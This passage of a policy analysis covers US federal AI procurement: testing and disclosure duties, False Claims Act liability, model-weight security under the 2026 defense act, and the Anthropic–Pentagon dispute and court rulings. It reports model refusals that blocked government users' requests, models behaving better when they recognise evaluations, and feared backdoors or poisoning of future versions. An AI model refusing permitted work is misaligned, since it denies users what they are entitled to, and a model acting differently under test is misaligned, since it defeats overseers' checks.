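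An agency that buys through a reseller has even less access to the facts. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon acknowledged this in its October 20 guidance on putting the neutrality principles into contracts. A reseller can't report a weakness that the developer hasn't told it about.

### What agencies can test

Once the notice arrives, the agency has to find out how serious the problem is. It needs to test both the old version and the new one to measure how much each helps with malicious code. The right to try the new version before the old one is retired makes this comparison possible, if the agency has people who can do it.

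Most agencies probably aren't equipped to assess a frontier model's cyber capabilities. According to Tillipman, their purchasing teams typically lack the necessary expertise, test environments and access to classified threat information. Agencies are better placed to test how a model handles ordinary work. A benefits office, for example, knows what a correctly processed claim looks like and can compare the model's answers with its own past decisions.

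The Government Accountability Office's survey of military AI projects suggests that even the Pentagon, which has far more technical staff than most agencies, has limited capacity to check its systems. On June 29, 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general announced a follow-up evaluation of AI recommendations (DoW Office of Inspector General, *Project Announcement*, 2026).

Agencies could instead rely on what developers tell them, but the record in cybersecurity is discouraging. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker 2024), the CSET report that proposed outside audits of AI suppliers, describes how the Pentagon at first let contractors attest to their own security. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they lacked many of the required protections, including some of the most basic. The Pentagon responded with three levels of assessment. At the lowest level, the contractor assesses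 itself, and the department has low confidence in the result. At the middle level, officials review the contractor's security plan and interview its staff. The highest level is the only one at which they visit and confirm that the contractor has carried out the plan.

Outside assessments cost more than self-assessments. Schoemaker cites estimates of about $14,300 a year for a company's cybersecurity self-assessment and $37,000 for an outside assessment with certification. Neither figure includes the cost of the security measures. These sums are trivial for OpenAI or Google, but not for a small company that resells their models. Auditing a frontier model would presumably cost much more than auditing a contractor's network, because the auditor would have to test how the model behaves across many kinds of requests.

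A central testing office could spare agencies from building this capacity separately. GSA has an agreement with CAISI for help with testing, but CAISI is small and also tests models for other purposes. The Pentagon is supposed to build its own capacity through the assessment framework that Congress ordered in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. Section 1533 of the act required the Pentagon to set up a team under its Chief Digital and AI Office by June 1, 2026, to write testing procedures and documentation standards. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress set no minimum level of performance. Developers will have replaced most of today's models by June 2027, when the framework is due.

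Even better-funded testers would face the problem that recent models often recognize evaluations and may behave better in them than with ordinary users. An acceptance test, which a buyer runs before accepting a product, therefore provides weaker evidence about a language model than about a truck or a radio. A bad result is still informative, since a model that helps write malicious code during a test will probably do so elsewhere, but a good result is harder to interpret. An agency can partly compensate by using realistic tasks and checking records of the model's actual use, though checking records requires continuing work after the purchase.

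GSA's March draft also let the government test models automatically without revealing its data or methods. Tillipman (2026) argues in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* that a vendor should at least know the criteria and have a process for fixing failures. Secrecy can also hurt the agency, because a developer penalized over a failed test will dispute the result, and the agency may have to reveal its method to defend it.

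### From correction to termination

If the agency confirms that the update weakened the model's safeguards, the simplest remedy is for the developer to restore the old filter or the previous version. Until it does, an agency buying under GSA's clause could suspend use of the model, which would protect the agency immediately but leave its staff without the tool.

If the developer refuses to fix the problem, termination for convenience is probably the easiest way for the agency to end a dispute over a technical test, but it is a weak penalty. To terminate for default, the agency would need evidence of a violation. It could cite the seven-day deadline and the date the notice arrived, but it would also have to show that the change was material.

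A duty to make "reasonable efforts" toward objectivity is much harder to enforce. A slanted answer doesn't prove a violation, because the developer may still have made reasonable efforts to prevent it. The agency would have to show that the developer failed to do something a reasonable developer would have done, and there is no settled method for removing political bias. The developer also holds most of the records about how it trained the model, and it could answer almost any complaint by producing its own bias tests and describing the steps it took.

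People also disagree about what an objective answer is. Two testers can read the same reply about immigration and find bias in opposite directions, and the official who chooses between them works for an administration with its own political aims. Tillipman criticized the March draft on these grounds. She accepted that the phrase "commercial efforts" softened the duty but thought a politically subjective standard would still cause trouble for the people managing the contract.

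The March draft's ban on refusals, which GSA later dropped, also conflicted with the draft's requirement that answers be truthful and trustworthy. Tillipman points out that developers often make a model refuse medical or legal questions because it may answer them confidently but wrongly. A vendor that removed those refusals would risk violating the truthfulness requirement, and the draft did not say who would bear the loss if an agency relied on a bad answer.

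Officials can more easily enforce requirements to provide documents. Harper reports that the Pentagon's guidance includes a form for choosing which disclosures a purchase needs, standard wording for solicitations, and contract language that each military department can adapt. The guidance recommends making the documents a formal part of a company's proposal. An agency can then easily spot a missing system card and reject the bid before the agency depends on the model. But officials can confirm that they have received a card without knowing whether it is accurate.

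### Liability under the False Claims Act

A developer that fails to report the weakened safeguard could lose its contract and face triple damages and penalties under the False Claims Act. Enforcing the Act depends less on agencies' technical skill, because a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered, usually 15 to 30 percent. An engineer who saw the failed safety tests could bring a case even if the agency had never tested the update.

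The developer would face this liability only if it had made a false claim for payment, or a false statement that mattered to one. Missing a deadline would not be enough. For example, it might have certified on an invoice that it had complied with the contract when it had not reported the change. Whoever brought the case would also have to prove knowledge and materiality, and the developer would probably contest both.

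The False Claims Act applies to a company that knew a claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. A developer that shut down its safety tests to avoid having anything to report would therefore run a serious risk of liability, while one that ran sensible tests and missed the problem would have a good defense, even though the agency received the same weakened model.

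In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that liability depends on what the company actually believed, not on an interpretation its lawyers could later defend as reasonable. Internal messages can therefore decide a case. If a developer's staff wrote that an update had clearly weakened the safeguards and that they ought to tell GSA, the company could not escape liability by arguing that "material" was ambiguous. But a developer that honestly thought its efforts toward objectivity were reasonable would be difficult to hold liable, so vague duties are hard to enforce here too.

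Large companies also divide knowledge among employees, so the engineers may know that a safeguard has failed while the staff who send invoices know only what the contract requires. In a 2010 case against Science Applications International Corporation, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government cannot prove a company's knowledge just by combining what different employees knew. A developer with no procedure for passing test results to its contracts team might benefit from this rule, but a court could also find the lack of one reckless.

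A violation is material if it would tend to influence the government's decision to pay. OMB told agencies to describe the neutrality requirements as material, and the Energy Department did so. The label helps the government but doesn't settle the question. In *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called the standard demanding and held that a minor violation does not meet it, even if the contract labels the requirement material.

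The Court also said that if an agency knows about a violation and keeps paying in full, that is strong evidence that the violation was not material. An agency that receives late notices, does nothing and pays every invoice could therefore weaken a later case. This is a risk with AI because an agency that has built its work around a model may prefer to keep using it while the developer fixes the fault.

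The government would then have to show what it lost. An agency that paid for a model to summarize documents, and got good summaries, may have lost little even if the same model had become more willing to write malicious code. Tripling a small loss would still yield small damages, though the penalties for individual claims could add up if the developer sent many invoices.

The company that pays damages may not be the one that weakened the model. Tillipman warns that whistleblowers have a reason to sue the main contractor, which made the certifications, even when a developer further up the supply chain controls the system. The False Claims Act also covers anyone who knowingly causes another company to submit a false claim, so a developer that hid the change from a reseller could be liable. Proving that would require evidence of what the developer knew about the reseller's promises to the government.

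Cybersecurity cases are the best guide to how the Justice Department might enforce AI terms. The law firm Freshfields describes a steady series of settlements in 2025 with companies that had accepted the Pentagon's security requirements without investing enough to understand and meet them. It expects a similar pattern for AI. Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026) reports two more settlements, one over small-business fraud and one over cybersecurity. These cases enforced older duties, not promises about how a model behaves. The best-known dispute over AI terms, between the Pentagon and Anthropic, began when the company refused new terms, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer breaks terms it has accepted.

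A security failure is also easier to prove than political bias in a model. An investigator can check whether a company encrypted its files or limited access to a server. This may be one reason to expect federal purchasing to work better for improving the security of AI models than their political neutrality.

### Section 1513 and the security of model weights

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, is the closest existing example of federal buying power applied to frontier-model security. It directs the Pentagon to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The Pentagon must then require contractors to meet those standards by amending its supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation or by "other similar action".

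AGORA's archive copy of the text, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), defines the covered technology to include model weights, source code, training data and the methods used to develop a system. The section's framework must address theft, tampering, poisoned data and insider threats. It must give priority to the most capable systems, and its strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of national security systems. None of the civilian terms is nearly as demanding.

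The section applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host a covered system under "a contract or other agreement" with the Pentagon. This wording seems to include other transaction agreements and to cover the weights on a developer's own servers as well as the copy it delivers. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put AI on classified networks (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Those networks protect the military's copy of a model, but a thief could try to take the same weights from the developer.

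A model that the Pentagon has not acquired falls outside the definition. A developer's most capable model may be one it has not yet released to anyone, and a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to want it. Developers may keep such models on the same protected systems as the ones they sell, in which case the rule would help indirectly, but section 1513 does not require them to.

The Pentagon can largely decide how strict to be. Section 1513 directs it to tailor the requirements narrowly and to weigh the security benefits against the cost of slowing AI development. Basumallik and colleagues contrast this with Hegseth's January strategy, which treats delay as the greater danger, and suggest that Congress may have to press the department to take the risks seriously.

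Congress also set no deadline for the framework or the contract rule. It required only a status update to its defense committees, due on June 16, 2026. The Washington Examiner commentary *Binders won't stop bullets*, published after that date, argues that the framework's content matters more than whether the update arrives. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have issued a rule putting section 1513 into contracts, so developers probably do not yet owe it any new security duties under that section.

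A companion provision, section 1512, requires a security policy for the department's AI within 180 days and a report to Congress by August 31, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). According to Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, the report must identify gaps in the department's practices and recommend any further powers or resources the department needs. The report could show whether the Pentagon has enough people to check contractors' security, but it does not itself bind any contractor.

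The program that section 1513 is supposed to build on is also in trouble. Congress told the Pentagon to extend existing security programs where feasible, and named CMMC, the certification for defense contractors. On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the phase of CMMC that would have required outside certification and began a 60-day review (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Contractors had complained about the cost, especially for small and medium-sized businesses.

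SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half supported the pause. In the meantime, the department relies on contractors' self-assessments and its own evaluations. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants a program that depends less on checks at a single point in time. That would suit AI, since a developer's systems and staff can change a lot between annual inspections. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force leading the review had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October.

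The objection about small businesses is weak when applied to frontier developers, which are few and rich. The theft of one model could also do far more damage than the theft of most contractors' files. The Pentagon could inspect every frontier developer without reviving certification for tens of thousands of other companies.

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed more specific duties. Their bill would cover AI contractors that have Pentagon deals worth at least $100 million and meet other conditions. Vincent reports that these companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights and report any theft of weights within 72 hours. They would have seven days to report worrying model behavior after finding it material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information remained accurate. Each certification would give the government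 a dated statement to compare with what the company knew, which would make a False Claims Act case easier to build. The Pentagon would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the rules.

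## How much federal business matters to developers

The bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand would cover only companies with Pentagon deals worth at least $100 million. Few software companies win a contract that large, but Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026), which averages more than $100 million a day. A developer of this size can afford to lose its federal sales. The larger risk is that a company that falls out with the government may also lose private customers and do worse in other federal decisions.

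### Federal payments and developers' revenue

There doesn't appear to be a reliable public total for federal spending on frontier models. Budget figures for AI also cover many other things. The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2026, for example, included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for drones and other vehicles. When an agency uses Claude through a cloud company or an integrator, its records may show only a purchase of cloud services or software.

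Contract announcements usually give a ceiling, which can be far more than the agency ends up paying. Anthropic announced its 2025 Pentagon award as a two-year agreement with a $200 million ceiling, which averages at most $100 million a year. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company after designating it a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Payments under the agreement therefore probably never came close to the ceiling.

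Anthropic's prospectus for its November 2026 initial public offering gives a better idea of actual payments. Contracts with government agencies brought in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion. If the percentage refers to that year, agencies paid Anthropic less than $46 million directly in total.

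The Pentagon award has since become even smaller relative to the company's revenue. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) gives its run rate, the annual revenue implied by its most recent sales, as $81 billion by November. A payment of $100 million would be about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue but 0.12% of that run rate. Anthropic warned investors that its growth may slow sharply, but even if the run rate fell by half, the payment would be about 0.25% of it.

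Federal awards are small for the other large developers too. The market research firm TBR calculated in *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir* that a $200 million award was 0.8% of OpenAI's rumored annual revenue run rate of $25 billion in early 2026, if the award's full ceiling is counted in one year. OpenAI has not yet published accounts like Anthropic's. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had more than $400 billion in revenue in 2025.

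xAI is in a different position because it merged with the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX told investors that strong relationships with federal agencies are critical to its business, Deccan Chronicle reports. xAI's own federal sales may be small, but its owner has a great deal of other federal business to protect.

### The losses Anthropic claimed in court

When Anthropic sued over its designation in March 2026, three of its executives gave the court sworn estimates of what the government's actions could cost the company, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public-sector business, expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of continuing contracts and subscriptions) from existing and expected Pentagon contracts.

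Ramasamy had also expected more than $500 million a year from the whole public sector in 2026, and multiple billions within five years. Even $500 million would have been about 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the year. The company's revenue was $33.24 billion in the nine months to September, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, and would pass $50 billion for the year if the fourth quarter matched the third.

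In a statement quoted in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*, Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said the wider losses depended on how customers interpreted the government's actions. If customers stopped using Claude only in their Pentagon work, hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk. If they decided that any dealings with Anthropic could endanger their federal contracts, revenue from defense contractors and other companies that depended on the Pentagon might fall by 50 to 100 percent. Allowing for how likely each customer was to take the broader view, Rao thought Anthropic could lose "multiple billions of dollars" that year. Its total sales since its founding were then a little over $5 billion.

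Anthropic's growth sped up in the first weeks of the dispute. On April 6 the company said its run rate had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. More than 1,000 business customers were each spending at least $1 million a year, twice as many as at the end of February. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic taps Google and Broadcom for yet more AI chips* (2026), this suggested that the dispute had hurt Anthropic's growth less than feared. By the third quarter, Anthropic was earning $5 billion about every four weeks.

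This growth doesn't prove that Rao was wrong, because Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute. Customers also had little time to act on the broader interpretation, since a federal judge in California blocked most of the government's measures on March 26. But Anthropic had good reason to stress the harm because it was asking for emergency relief. The federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend a separate designation, described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The later accounts fit that description fairly well. A loss of $3 billion would be painful but equal to about 6% of what Anthropic was on course to earn in 2026.

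### Sales, suppliers and reputation

Anthropic's figure of less than 1% probably leaves out many sales made through cloud companies and defense contractors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell its models, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had used Claude through Anthropic's partners since March 2025.

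Anthropic also depends on the cloud companies for computing power, and Rijo reports that it has committed to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for it. All three sell to the Pentagon, so Hegseth's original ban on defense contractors doing any business with Anthropic could, if taken literally, have left the company unable to train and run its models. The Pentagon's formal letter was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department.

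Some customers became cautious anyway. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, said more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns. The dispute disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions, and one financial technology company halved a planned $10 million contract. A partner working for the Food and Drug Administration switched to a rival's model, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected sales. The negotiations and the lost FDA work alone came to about $280 million, nearly three times the Pentagon award's maximum annual average. Much of this was business Anthropic hoped to win, so the total may overstate what the company lost.

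Banks may be especially sensitive to a supplier's standing because they also answer to federal regulators. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic was still warning investors in October of "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contract protections.

By March, Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from outside investors. One investor told Rao that the Pentagon had asked several of the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude. Rao feared that investors would avoid a company that was losing customers, and that customers would avoid a company that was struggling to raise money. Neither happened, and in November Anthropic priced its shares above its announced range, in an offering expected to raise about $68.5 billion. But The Straits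 Times reports that Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, so it would still owe a lot of money if a future dispute drove customers away.

### Classified work and other federal decisions

Companies can take years to qualify for classified work. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. A developer that gives up this work may struggle to return, because its rivals will have gained experience and customers in the meantime. TBR argues that Anthropic's exclusion made OpenAI the default substitute for defense buyers, and that this position is worth much more to OpenAI than a $200 million award.

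Developers also need the government's goodwill because it makes many other decisions that affect their business. The clearest example is the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, told potential investors that the government could shut the company down. If we assume that the controls cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue for the three weeks they lasted, it would have lost about $265 million at its second-quarter pace of $11.5 billion per quarter. That is more than the Pentagon award's two-year ceiling.

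Officials may have imposed the controls for reasons unrelated to the contract dispute. A developer could still conclude that it is safer to stay on good terms with people who have this much power over its products. At a hearing in March, Anthropic's lawyer asked for a promise that officials would not retaliate before the next court date, and the Justice Department's lawyer refused, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*.

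### A rule for accepting or refusing a condition

A simple rule can combine these pressures. A developer accepts a condition when

F + P + E > C

- F is the federal revenue it would lose by refusing.
- P is the private revenue it would lose if the government simply stopped buying, because some customers want a supplier in good federal standing.
- E is the expected cost of punishment, meaning the probability that the government retaliates multiplied by the further losses this would cause.
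- C is the cost of complying. It includes engineering work, delayed releases, customers and employees who leave in protest, and the value the company places on any principle it would have to give up.

All four amounts must cover the same period. Using profit instead of revenue would be more exact, because a developer that loses a customer no longer pays to serve that customer.

The example below uses a developer with annual revenue of $80 billion, close to Anthropic's run rate in November. The percentages for P and E are assumptions chosen to show how the rule works. F is the highest possible figure for that award, reached only if the Pentagon spends the full ceiling.

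| Term | Assumption | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| F | The Pentagon spends all of a $200 million ceiling over two years | $100 million |
| P | 0.5% of revenue depends on federal standing | $400 million |
| E | 10% chance of a punishment that costs 5% of revenue | $400 million |
| F + P + E | | $900 million |

This developer would accept any condition that cost it less than $900 million a year. If it considered only the contract, its limit would be $100 million. Doubling the award would raise the $900 million limit by $100 million, while doubling the chance of punishment would raise it by $400 million. The government therefore gains more leverage over a company this large by threatening it than by buying more from it.

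Most of the civilian conditions cost so little that even a small contract makes them worth accepting. Delaying a new model by a month costs much more, about $330 million if the model would have raised revenue by 5%. The developer would not accept that delay for the Pentagon contract alone, but it would to protect its private business and avoid punishment.

The rule is less useful for predicting what a company will do when it objects on principle. Before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Hegseth had told the company he would designate it a supply chain risk, so the chance of punishment was much higher than 10%. Suppose Anthropic put the chance at 80% and the loss at $2 billion, the low end of "multiple billions". E alone would then have been $1.6 billion, more than a sixth of its run rate at the end of 2025.

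Anthropic refused anyway. It may have expected the courts to limit the damage, but it also told the California court that dropping its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Outsiders can't estimate that harm in dollars. Complying could also have driven away some of the customers who supported its refusal.

Courts can reduce the harm developers expect from punishment, but they do much less to protect federal sales. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. It was suing over the further penalties (E in the rule). If developers expect to win such cases quickly, the government's threats will influence them less.

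### One-dollar prices and dependence

The OneGov offers of 2025 cost each agency a dollar or less, which made F almost zero. Developers presumably accepted these prices because they wanted users, later sales and a good reputation with the government. A threat to cancel the deals could still work, but only by putting those prospects at risk.

Low prices can also make an agency dependent on its supplier. An agency has little reason to limit its use of a model that costs a dollar, so its staff may build the model into their daily work and write software around it. Replacing the model would then mean paying to retrain people, rewrite that software and test everything again. When the introductory price ends, the developer can more easily raise the price or resist a new condition.

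The Pentagon faced a similar problem with Claude, though its agreement was worth far more than a dollar. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the department required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it.

Under the newer usage-based prices, the agencies that use a model most can withhold the most revenue from its developer, but they would also have the most trouble replacing the model. A developer has little reason to fear losing a customer that can't switch, so OMB's instruction to keep switching between vendors practical may increase an agency's bargaining power more than a larger budget would.

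## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

The Pentagon already depended on Claude when it told Anthropic to give up its limits on military use. Anthropic refused to give up two of them, and what followed is the best test so far of how much federal buying power can influence a frontier developer. Two federal courts have ruled on the government's response and reached different results. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the most detailed history, and the two sides disputed very little of it.

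### Negotiations from autumn 2025

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department said Anthropic would first have to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was already looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 the military policy permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. Anthropic agreed to remove most of the remaining restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

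Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4 to March 4. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, he argued that Congress had not written existing law with AI's capabilities in mind, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

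Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on February 12. Hegseth, who had ordered on January 9 that the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language, said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

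### The ultimatum and the announcements

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other vendors had never raised them, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to military systems and the second that it is essential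 to them.

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phaseout for those that relied on it, such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate the company. He also forbade any business that deals with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

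Civilian agencies began complying that day. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi platform, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury and the State Department also cut ties, and the agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile issued stop-work orders.

The paperwork for the designation came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo on the risk, dated March 2, and Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes the next day. The department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products.

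Negotiations were still going on the morning of March 4, when Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". Two days earlier, Michael had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security.

### Two accounts of the risk

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during combat if the company thought the military had crossed one of its limits. He called Claude a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He added that Anthropic had become hostile in the press, and that one of its executives had questioned how the military was using Claude during a military operation.

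According to Michael's later statement to the court, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 4 meeting that the department could call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of the limits. This is probably the Pentagon's best evidence. Anthropic was offering to loosen a ban, but a commander who needed the exception would have had to wait for a supplier's permission during an operation.

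Anthropic's answer was mainly technical. Once its model is running on the military's systems, the company cannot see what users ask, change the model or shut it down. The model does not change by itself, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before deploying it. The two limits were contractual promises, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

The government produced no evidence against this account and stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. It argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. That is more plausible, because testers can miss behavior that a developer has deliberately hidden. But any developer could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models, which left distrust of Anthropic as its only remaining argument.

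Thayer, whose think tank supported the government, replied that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth relied on 10 U.S.C. 3252, which applies to the Pentagon, and 41 U.S.C. 4713, which covers the whole government. Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to hear challenges under section 4713, while challenges under section 3252 start in an ordinary trial court. Anthropic filed its section 3252 challenge in California.

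| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defense act | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology |
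| Notice to the supplier beforehand | Not in the statute | Required, unless national security is urgent |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation set aside, August 27, 2026 | Exclusion upheld 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |

Under either statute, an official has to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

The differences in wording explain much of the split. An American company that openly insists on a contract term is hard to call an adversary, but it is plainly a "person". "Subvert" also implies hostility, whereas people can manipulate a machine just by operating it.

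### The California ruling

Lin held that Congress had aimed section 3252 at covert acts, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in a product, and not at a company's open position in a negotiation. She found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She reasoned that the definition of an adversary would no longer limit the secretary if it covered any vendor that asked difficult questions or held out for particular terms.

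Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped safeguards. Hegseth had to explain to congressional committees which less intrusive measures the department had considered, but he discussed none in his six identical letters. Under the department's own rules, the risk assessment should come from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, wrote this one instead, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext.

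On the First Amendment claim, Lin asked whether Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for its punishment. She relied on Hegseth's attack on the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and on the memo's claim that the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile in the press. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused privately, and she found that it had not proved this.

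Hegseth's ultimatum had let Anthropic avoid punishment by accepting the term, so one step in her argument is open to doubt. She inferred that accepting it would not have spared the company, because the government had told her it feared Anthropic would secretly alter Claude regardless of the contract's terms.

Lin held that the government had also violated due process. Because it had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, it owed the company notice and a chance to respond first, unless there was an emergency. She cited a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier in favor of Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company. With advance notice, Anthropic could have corrected the claim that it had access to deployed models.

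Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. She also left the Pentagon free to use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

### The order to defense contractors

Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings extended to business unrelated to anything the Pentagon was buying. Section 3252 would not affect a company that sells boots to the Army and uses Claude to answer its customers' emails, because those emails have nothing to do with a national security system. Under Hegseth's order, the company would have had to stop using Claude or stop selling to the Army.

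Lin called this a "secondary boycott". The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban, and asked her to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. She declined because he had stated the ban in unqualified terms, "effective immediately", and had not withdrawn it by August. The department could also enforce it quietly by turning down companies that disobeyed. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer had refused to agree to an injunction against the ban and said the department would "take action as needed".

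She held that the ban exceeded Hegseth's authority. That part of her ruling looks secure, because the government never defended the ban on its merits and the D.C. Circuit case concerned only the Pentagon's own supply chain.

But the ban affected private companies before any court ruled on it. Several law firms sent alerts suggesting that defense contractors reconsider their relationships with Anthropic. Contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. Lin issued the preliminary injunction on March 26, almost four weeks after Hegseth's post.

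### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit had signaled doubts about Anthropic's case months before it ruled. It refused in April to suspend the section 4713 exclusion, and at the hearing on May 19 Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the court's opinion in September, and Rao joined it.

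Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk the statute covers. He noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also cited the dispute over the overseas operation, which he said left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

Lin had looked at much of the same evidence and found it weak. The best-known refusal, in 2025, involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. These incidents are poor evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model, but better evidence that a user might not get the expected help from Claude, and the majority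 read section 4713 as requiring no more than that.

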